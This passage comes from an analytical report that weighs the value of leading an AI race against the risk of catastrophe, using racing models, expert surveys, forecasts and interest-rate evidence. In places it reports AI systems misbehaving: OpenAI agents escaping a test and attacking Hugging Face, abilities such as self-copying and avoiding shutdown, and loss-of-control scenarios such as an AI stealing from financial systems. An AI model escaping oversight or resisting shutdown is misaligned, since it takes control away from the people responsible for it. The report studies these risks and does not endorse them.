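But a lead might make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues argue that fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear were unjustified. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would be decisive, racing to build it raises the risk of a great-power war. In the example above, a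 lead that raised the yearly chance of war to 1.5% would cost 1% of output a year instead of saving 1%.

Political scientists also use indices of national power. The best known, the Composite Index of National Capability, averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. It measures resources but not how well countries use them. For much of the 1980s, it ranked the Soviet Union above the United States.

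AI would be hard to add to such an index. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them on. One can count chips at least roughly, but Rendall and colleagues note that assessments of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) offers a qualitative model of how AI contributes to national power and leaves the numbers to future work. Even a good index would only rank countries, without showing how much better off a country is for moving up.

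Wargames test how people would use an advantage or react to a rival's. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players act as senior officials on the National Security Council and recommend how the American government should respond. Designers of such a game could ask players how much they would pay or risk to keep a lead. But the designers would have invented the capabilities involved, so the answers would show how much players value an imagined weapon, not whether AI will produce it.

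The closest historical comparison is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. During those four years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, so the monopoly didn't let the United States dictate to its main rival. It may still have been worth a lot, because nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have done if the United States hadn't had it.

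A lead in AI could be worth more or less than the early American lead in nuclear weapons. The United States had few bombs in those years, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to speed up all later military innovation, which might make a lead grow instead of shrink. But spies helped the Soviet Union catch up, and copying a stolen AI model is much easier than building a bomb from stolen designs.

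### How a lead changes the chance of winning

Economists who study conflict describe the link between strength and victory with a contest function. In its most common form, if one state has strength x and the other has strength y,

chance that the first state wins = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The exponent r measures how decisive strength is. At r = 0, both sides are equally likely to win regardless of strength. As r rises, the stronger side becomes more likely to win.

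| r | Chance of winning with a 10% lead | Chance of winning with a 2:1 lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 52% | 62% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% |
| 3.4 | 58% | 91% |
| 4 | 59% | 94% |

The value of a lead is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the value of victory. Moving from equality to a 2:1 lead adds 17 percentage points at r = 1 and 44 points at r = 4, so the same lead is worth more than two and a half times as much at the higher r. A 10% lead is worth little anywhere in the table, and r would have to be about 23 for it to give a 90% chance of victory. Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead of months therefore requires either an extraordinarily decisive contest or AI progress so fast that a few months produce a very large gap in strength.

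Nobody has measured r for AI, but Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, estimated it for conventional battles. The estimates were 0.70 for 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and 3.42 for 188 observations from the Second World War. The figures aren't directly comparable because the first is based on numbers of soldiers and the second on ratings of combat power. Both also describe single battles, and winning battles doesn't guarantee winning the war. Hwang cites research by the military analyst Stephen Biddle suggesting that tactics can sometimes make superior numbers almost irrelevant.

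For AI, it isn't clear what to count as strength. If a country's military power grew with the square of its number of chips, an r of 2 for military power would be an r of 4 for chips. Some economists use a function in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' strengths rather than their ratio. Hwang tentatively concluded that the ratio version fits the seventeenth-century battles better.

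### One state's gain is another's loss

Military advantage is what economists call a positional good, because its value to a country depends on having more of it than others do. Unlike economic growth, it can't benefit every country at once. Suppose two states would each pay $10 trillion to win an AI race instead of losing it. Their combined gain is the same whichever one wins. An analyst who added $10 trillion to the world's gains from AI because the United States might win would therefore have to subtract $10 trillion for China's loss.

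The race can make both sides worse off. In the standard contest model that Hwang analyses, two evenly matched states each spend r/4 of the prize on trying to win it. At r = 1, they each spend $2.5 trillion for a 50% chance of winning a $10 trillion prize. At r = 2, they spend $10 trillion between them, as much as the prize is worth. Defence budgets are an even poorer guide to the stakes than they first appear, because spending $900 billion a year is consistent with a prize worth $3.6 trillion a year at r = 1 or $1.8 trillion at r = 2.

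The prize isn't always purely positional. The losing country may benefit from the winner's technology, and a lead that prevented a war would help both sides. People in other countries may also care who wins. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable, and a world total should include that harm. The value of avoiding tyranny is separate from the value to any one state of coming first.

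### The risk a racing state would accept

A positional prize can still persuade a state to take large risks. Suppose a government values its own victory at 1, an AI catastrophe at 0 and a safe victory by its rival at 1 − e. If it holds back, the rival wins safely, which is worth 1 − e. If it races, it wins unless catastrophe strikes. With a probability of catastrophe p, racing is worth 1 − p. The government prefers to race when

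1 − p > 1 − e, or p < e

A government's break-even risk is e, the loss it expects from a rival's victory as a fraction of the loss it expects from catastrophe, with both measured against its own victory. A government that thinks a rival's victory would be 30% as great a loss as catastrophe would accept up to a 30% chance of catastrophe to win.

We can calculate e from the values of the three outcomes. As in the first section, suppose that winning is worth ten years of income and catastrophe costs a hundred. If losing the race costs ten years, the gap between winning and losing is 20 and the gap between winning and catastrophe is 110, so e is 20/110, or 18%. This is double the break-even risk of 9% without a rival, because holding back now means losing ten years of income instead of losing nothing. If catastrophe costs 400 years of income, e falls to about 5%.

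If both states value the outcomes in the same way, however, their combined value is 2 − e whichever of them wins safely. Racing changes only which state wins and adds a chance of catastrophe, so their joint break-even risk is zero.

The calculation so far assumes that a racing state is sure to beat its rival. If it wins with probability w, and catastrophe is equally likely whoever wins, its break-even risk falls to we / (1 − (1 − w)e). With e at 30%, this gives 18% for an even race. With a 2:1 lead, it gives 22% if r is 1 and 29% if r is 4. A less certain victory always lowers the break-even risk, but in this example lowering e from 30% to 10% would reduce it more than lowering r from 4 to 1.

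### When the rival's AI is dangerous too

Holding back is less attractive if the rival may cause a catastrophe anyway. If the rival's victory carries a probability q of catastrophe, holding back is worth (1 − q)(1 − e), and the break-even risk rises from e to e + q(1 − e). With e at 30% and q at 10%, the break-even risk is 37%. If the rival's AI is exactly as dangerous as the state's own, holding back gives up the victory without making anyone safer, so a state that cares at all who wins prefers to race however high the risk is.

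Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early model of this problem, in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Enmity between the teams, e, ranges from 0 to 1. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability of disaster is one minus the winner's level of safety.

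If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the disaster risk with n teams is 1 − µ/(en), or zero when µ is at least en. With two teams, enmity (e) of 10% and µ of 0.05, the risk is 75%, far above the 10% that either team would accept if its rival were safe. Neither team wants to take full precautions, because it would then lose to a rival whose AI still had a 75% chance of causing disaster.

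Enmity is therefore a limit only on the risk a state would accept against a safe rival, not on the risk that a race produces. In the model, the risk from a race falls as µ rises, meaning that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. It also depends on what the teams know, as these results for two teams with µ = 1 show.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, e = 1 | Disaster risk, e = 0.5 |
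|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Knowing more can increase the danger because a team that learns it is behind, or only just ahead, has more reason to cut corners. Having more competitors can also increase the danger. With five teams, e = 1 and no information, the risk is 80%.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that stays careful while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below 50%, of coming first. Both countries accelerate, whatever the other does, when

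(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If x is 20%, accelerating is worthwhile as long as the shared cost is less than 30% of the gap between coming first and second. When the cost is larger, mutual restraint becomes stable, but a race is stable too, because a country can't avoid the cost by holding back alone.

Abraham and colleagues leave all of these quantities as symbols. They mention estimates that AI could be worth $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide, but the two countries might get most of that value whichever came first, so it is not an estimate of A − B. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has sliders for readers to enter their own estimates.

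Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further: they assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and ask when a state would do better to pause. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Neither fact affects the algebra, but the 15% is a judgement based on expert surveys.

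They value winning at 1, losing safely at 1 − W and catastrophe at −C. On the scale used above, this gives e = W/(1 + C). Their conditions for pausing then depend only on e, the state's position in the race and how much a capability advantage affects the result. The table applies their formulas to the case where that effect is strong. "Ahead" means the state has a 73% chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and "behind" means it has a 27% chance.

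| Position | Pauses even if the rival races | Does whatever the rival does | Races even if the rival pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | e below 19% | e of 19–72% | e above 72% |
| Level | e below 10% | e of 10–39% | e above 39% |
| Behind | e below 7% | e of 7–26% | e above 26% |

A trailing state is the hardest to persuade to pause, because pausing would give up its best chance of overtaking. Pausing becomes easier to justify if capability has a weaker effect on the result. For example, doubling the model's measure of uncertainty raises the limits for evenly matched states from 10% and 39% to 32% and 57%. The model covers a single decision and assumes that the race ends when one state succeeds. If the loser kept building its own AI, the risk would continue after the first success.

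In the earlier example, a government that put the cost of catastrophe at 100 years of income had an e of 18%. It would pause if it were ahead, though only just, and otherwise do whatever its rival did. A government that put the cost at 400 years, with an e of 5%, would pause in all three positions.

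## Estimates of the probability of catastrophe

A government that knows its break-even risk still needs an estimate of the actual risk to compare it with. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but AI has never caused a catastrophe on the scale considered here. The published figures are therefore judgements, taken from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting tournaments and statements by people who build AI. Financial markets also offer some indirect evidence.

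### Surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean, and an expected cost based on the mean would be about three times as large as one based on the median.

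AI Impacts gave other researchers slightly different questions. The median was again 5% for the same outcome within the next 100 years, and 10% for extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Naming a specific cause probably made disaster easier to imagine. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that between 41.2% and 51.4% of researchers gave more than a 10% chance, depending on the question.

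AI Impacts conducted the fourth round of its survey of researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the main question. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

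The median doubled from 5% to 10% between the two rounds, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so the doubling overstates the change in opinion. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If nearly half already say 10% or more, the median can jump that far when only a few people change their answers.

The sample is another reason for caution. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10%), and analysed 1,580 of them. It thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which it recruits. In the 2023 round, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring but doesn't show whether worried people were more likely to answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the concern that surveys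 of this kind may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 round and the attention it drew to speculative dangers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods replies that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey is. Still, the survey's results can depend heavily on how a question is worded. In the latest round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about machines being able to take over every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098.

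Estimates depend even more on who answers than on how the question is worded. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was 50.5%. They had chosen to attend, and their question included the word "unimpeded", so their answers are weak evidence of what AI researchers think.

Asking AI systems doesn't help either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a study that asked 241 models from 33 developers the survey's question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models probably agree because they learned from the published polls.

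### The 2022 tournament and its successor

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with superforecasters and experts in various dangers to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

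Tournament forecasters also estimated the probability of a less severe catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) a question with the same threshold. The table compares the median forecasts. The 2026 forecasts do not assume any particular speed of AI progress. They come from a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek.

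| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

Superforecasters' long-run estimates hardly moved over four years of rapid progress in AI. The experts' estimates fell by more than half, but the 2022 tournament and LEAP surveyed different experts, so the fall doesn't show that experts became less worried. The tournament was about existential risk and probably attracted experts who already took it seriously, while LEAP covers AI much more broadly. About half of the experts also dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Part of the 2022 gap between experts and superforecasters may therefore reflect which experts took part and stayed.

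The LEAP forecasts depend heavily on the speed of AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert sees a 1% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and 5% and 10% if it is rapid. The median expert attributes about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the slow case and about two-thirds in the rapid case. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt.

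These forecasts are already a little out of date. LEAP collected them by June 10, 2026, and in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. We don't yet know how much this changed the forecasters' minds.

### Why the two camps disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to spend eight weeks looking for the sources of their disagreement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were experts referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that has long taken AI risk seriously. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from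 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The two groups understood each other's arguments and could summarise them well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

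The worried group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this around 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

These differences arose because the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many cases in which a more intelligent species drove less intelligent ones to extinction, as people did with large mammals on most continents. The worried group was also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps.

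Readers of the study disagreed about how much that last difference should count against the worried group. One said that predicting something unprecedented requires explaining why the future will differ from the past, which takes a longer argument than saying that it won't. Another replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, and that failing to persuade people with a good forecasting record is evidence against an argument. The point about persuasion has some force, but superforecasters earned their record on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody knows whether their skill carries over to unprecedented events several decades away.

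The participants also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, which evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected one of the top questions to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The attack on Hugging Face is the kind of real-world demonstration that sceptics said would influence them more than theory, but breaking out of a test falls far short of being able to survive independently and resist shutdown.

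The groups' forecasts were surprisingly close over a much longer period. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing within a thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, which matters a great deal if future losses are discounted. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a loss 400 years away counts for less than 2% as much as the same loss today, so two people who agreed about the odds over a thousand years could still put very different values on the expected cost if they disagreed about when the catastrophe was likely to happen.

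### What a poor record on AI progress implies

Forecasters have repeatedly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster thought AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert thought 2030. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2022 gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. In the latest round, that date was 2042.

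People who underestimated the speed of progress should probably raise their estimates of the risk, but not necessarily by much. The LEAP medians for a catastrophe by 2050 are 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. Someone who moves 30 percentage points of probability from the slow case to the rapid one should add 0.3 × 4, or 1.2 points. Even someone who became certain of rapid progress would reach only 5%. (This treats the medians as if they were one person's forecasts, which is a simplification.)

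A forecaster who put the probability at 10% or 20% by 2050 would have to think rapid progress is more dangerous than the panel does. A wrong guess about a mathematics competition is little evidence of greater danger. In some respects it might even be evidence that the danger is lower, since a forecaster who underestimated AI's abilities may also have underestimated its value for defence.

Forecasters who expect faster AI progress don't always consider catastrophe more likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert, but the superforecasters' estimate of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 is half that of the experts.

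### What people who build AI say

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within the next decade, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The article's summary gives the period as "this decade", which would be shorter.

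Others have given higher figures. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no period stated. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable.

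Heads of AI companies seldom give a number, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic said at an Axios conference in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". He didn't say that this meant extinction. According to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, the prominent alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, though "meaningful" could mean 1% or 30%.

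These people know more about the newest systems than almost anyone else, but their statements aren't representative of opinion in the companies, partly because a researcher who thinks the risk is 0.5% rarely makes the news. Irving's estimate comes from a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI. The Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, published by SMARTmania, reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives a figure of at least 10%, which he calls absurdly high. His colleague Mary Phuong tells viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

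### Different questions, different numbers

Many of these estimates describe different events, as the table shows.

| Event | Who estimated it | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | LEAP experts | By 2050 | 62% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | LEAP experts | By 2100 | 5% |
| AI causes human extinction | AI experts in the 2022 tournament | By 2100 | 3% |
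| AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | AI Impacts' latest round | None stated | 10% |

The last figure is higher than the two above it partly because it has no deadline and partly because disempowerment need not kill anyone. A researcher could count it as permanent disempowerment if humanity survived in comfort while AI systems made every important decision. A method that counts only lives lost would add nothing to the expected cost for that outcome.

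The word "catastrophe" covers an even wider range. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which researchers at MIT and elsewhere asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. A harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to reach that level by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. NDTV condensed this into a single 10% chance of catastrophic harm. That figure can't summarise the 18 risks, even though they are certainly not independent. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%.

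LEAP's experts considered a similar level of damage much less likely, giving at most a one-in-four chance that AI would cause 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2031. The MIT study's inclusion of democracy and privacy cannot fully explain so large a difference, which suggests that the panels disagree about the near future as well.

Estimates of "loss of control" are even harder to compare. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were briefly out of their developers' control, so in a weak sense a loss of control has already happened. Christiano warns of a permanent loss of control with catastrophic results. If a survey question doesn't specify "permanent" and "catastrophic", respondents could give a very high probability even if they expect no deaths.

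Some estimates are also conditional. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) distinguishes p(doom), which usually means the probability of human extinction this century, from the probability of extinction once transformative AI exists. Suppose there is a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2100, and a 10% chance that it then causes extinction before the century ends. If weaker AI poses no such risk, the overall chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is 6%. Williams's 70% is conditional too, and his overall estimate could be much lower if he thought regulation or a slowdown was likely.

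Even the panels' organisers can misreport what their questions measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented the answers to one question as the probability of the events themselves. It needed revision after critics noticed that the question asked forecasters to predict how the panel would later judge what had happened.

### From a cumulative probability to a hazard rate

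To compare estimates with different deadlines, we can convert them into hazard rates. If the probability of catastrophe over T years is P, and the danger is the same every year, then

hazard rate = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

LEAP's experts gave a 5% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Over the 74.5 years from the middle of 2026 to the end of 2100, that is equivalent to a constant hazard rate of about 0.07% a year.

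The panel also gave figures for 2030 and 2050, so we can check whether the implied annual hazard changes over time. If the chance of catastrophe is 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, then a world that reaches 2050 without one has a 96.9% chance (0.95/0.98) of avoiding one for the next 50 years. This works out to a hazard of 0.06% a year.

| Assumption about AI progress | Hazard to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
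|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.02% a year | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| None (overall view) | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| Rapid | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

If progress is rapid, the estimated yearly risk halves after 2050. This may be because forecasters think the risk is greatest while powerful AI is still new. However, medians from many people need not be consistent with each other, so the differences between periods may not mean much.

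Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade equals at least 1.05% a year, which is close to Jones's illustrative 1%. It is about 15 times the panel's overall rate, and for a worse disaster. If Hubinger had meant the end of 2030, as the newspaper's summary implied, the rate would be about 2.4% a year. The one-time 1% risk in Jones's later paper equals only 0.05% to 0.1% a year when spread over one or two decades. That is in line with the estimates of LEAP's experts, although Jones cites the AI Impacts medians of 5% and 10%.

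The main AI Impacts question has no deadline, so we can't convert its 10% into a hazard rate at all.

### What interest rates can reveal

Investors have money at stake, so some economists look to financial markets for a more honest forecast. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish make the best-known argument of this kind in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, which concerns the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation).

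People save in order to have more money later. If they expect AI to make them much richer, they have less need of the extra money. If they expect AI to kill them, they have no use for it. In both cases they would rather spend now, so they save less and borrow more, and interest rates rise. A simplified version of the standard equation is

r = ρ + γg + h

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of their consumption and h is the hazard rate of extinction. As before, γ is risk aversion.

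Suppose that ρ is 1% and γ is 1. With 2% growth and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. It rises to 11% if people expect either 10% growth with no risk of extinction or 2% growth with an 8% yearly chance of extinction. An economist who saw only the 11% rate couldn't tell whether investors expected faster growth or a higher risk of extinction.

A low real interest rate is more informative than a high one, because it suggests that investors expect neither rapid growth nor catastrophe. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from the long-term rates they observed that markets put little weight on transformative AI arriving within the next few decades. They support the link between growth and interest rates with data from many countries, which show that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth.

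The test can detect only strong beliefs, though. If every investor shared the LEAP experts' overall estimate of a 0.07% annual hazard, interest rates would rise by 0.07 percentage points, which is too little to notice. The growth forecasts would have a similarly small effect. Karger's survey gives a 14% chance of rapid AI progress, which would raise long-run growth by about one point. With γ at 1, that chance would add about 0.14 points to the interest rate. If investors shared Hubinger's view, rates on ten-year loans would be at least one point higher. Low rates are therefore some evidence that investors disagree with Hubinger, but they are consistent with the LEAP experts' forecasts.

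In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields should have risen if each release had made investors expect faster growth or greater danger. On average they fell, and they stayed lower for weeks. Yields fell on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected government bonds and corporate bonds.

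In Andrews and Farboodi's model, this means investors lowered their forecasts of consumption growth, came to see extreme outcomes as less likely, or both. Those outcomes include both extinction and an economy of limitless abundance, and the test, like the theory, can't distinguish between them. Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower rates by making people save as a precaution, but Andrews and Farboodi found that it didn't appear to drive their results.

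The result is easy to over-interpret because bond prices respond to surprises. If investors had expected an even better model, an impressive release could lower their expectations even while they still believed that AI would transform the economy. The study also covers only two years of releases, and other news may have moved bonds in the same weeks. Its sample ends well before the systems and incidents that alarmed researchers in 2026.

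Interest rates may not be a reliable measure of beliefs about AI. Central banks, government borrowing and ageing populations also affect rates, and any of these could hide a modest effect from AI. Markets may also be slow to correct a mistake about extinction risk. An investor who thinks prices understate this risk can borrow and spend the money now, but could never collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. Few people would run down their savings because of such a belief, and few lenders would let them borrow heavily.

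Finally, the growth term in the equation refers to the consumption of people who save. If AI causes an economic boom but most people expect to lose their jobs, they have good reason to save more. Interest rates could then fall even though investors are convinced that transformative AI is coming.

### AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applies a similar idea to the stock market. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, considers households that fear a sudden improvement in AI would take away much of their income. They want to insure themselves by owning the AI companies that would benefit, but founders and early investors hold much of the ownership privately. The households therefore buy the publicly traded AI shares, which pushes up their price.

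In the paper's main example, the AI breakthrough raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less than before (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). If this has a 1% chance of happening in each period, AI shares cost about twice as much relative to their dividends as other shares do. High prices for AI shares could thus partly reflect fear of AI as well as hope for it.

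The risk of extinction reduces this premium, because shares are worthless as insurance if nobody survives to receive the dividends. The premium depends on the chance of a breakthrough that people survive. That chance is 1% if a breakthrough has a 1% probability and no risk of extinction, and also if it has a 2% probability and a 50% risk of extinction. Share prices therefore can't be used to separate the effects of expected growth and extinction risk on interest rates.

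The model shows that such a motive could matter but doesn't test whether it does. The paper's charts show that technology shares have become expensive relative to the rest of the market, but investors without this motive would also pay high prices if they expected large profits. The size of the effect depends on assumptions that nobody can check, such as how much income households would lose.

Another reason for care is that AI agents wrote almost the entire paper, apart from a preface by Chen. In the preface, Chen warns that one of the paper's results is wrong as written. According to that result, a household that cannot insure itself may want to block AI development that would benefit society as a whole. Chen explains that this holds only if the model leaves out the risk of extinction.

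## The money value of a catastrophe and of reducing its risk

Calculating the expected cost of a 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe requires a money value for the loss. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, the best-known estimate.

### Posner's price for extinction

Posner started from research by Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy on the value of a statistical life (VSL), according to The Harvard Crimson. VSL research looks at what people give up for safety, such as the pay cut a police officer would take for a less dangerous beat. For extinction, though, Posner valued each life at only $50,000. At that value, $600 trillion corresponds to 12 billion lives, nearly twice the number of people alive in 2004, so he presumably counted some future people too.

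He used a much higher value for American lives. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported a talk in which he priced a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion (a thousand trillion dollars), based on $7 million per life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. By these figures, losing 100 million Americans is worse than human extinction, which he priced at $600 trillion. At $7 million each, 12 billion lives would come to $84 quadrillion, or 140 times that price.

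In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) complained that Posner developed his framework thinly and applied it unevenly. The two prices support this criticism. Parson also notes that Posner set aside superintelligent machines as a danger that would first require decades of scientific advances. Posner did analyse the risk that a particle accelerator might start a chain reaction that destroyed the Earth. Scientists at Brookhaven, an American laboratory, put the chance at no more than 1 in 500,000 a year, while a team at CERN in Europe put it at no more than 1 in 500 million. With a loss of $600 trillion, the expected cost is at most $1.2 billion a year on the first estimate and $1.2 million on the second.

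In that case, the value of a life mattered less than the probability, which was uncertain by a factor of a thousand. For AI, the value of a life can matter more, because many estimates of the probability lie between 1% and 10%, a tenfold range, while Posner's two values for a life differ by a factor of 140.

A government implicitly prices a disaster when it decides how much to spend on preventing it. If it refuses to pay $1 billion to remove a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, it is treating extinction as a loss of less than $1 quadrillion. The Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to pricing extinction at all and calls the $600 trillion figure an unintentional reductio ad absurdum, but the government's spending decision implies a price even if nobody states one.

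### Pricing scenarios in which people lose control of AI

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, used Posner's figure in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but only 12 were specific enough to price. Four of the 12 end in extinction. The table shows how they priced extinction and the eight smaller disasters.

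| Scenario | Loss | How they priced it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI steals from financial systems | $3 billion | The amount stolen | Theft moves money, so the real damage could be smaller or much larger |
| AI email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | Medical costs if another 1% of American adults had an anxiety disorder | Omits the suffering itself |
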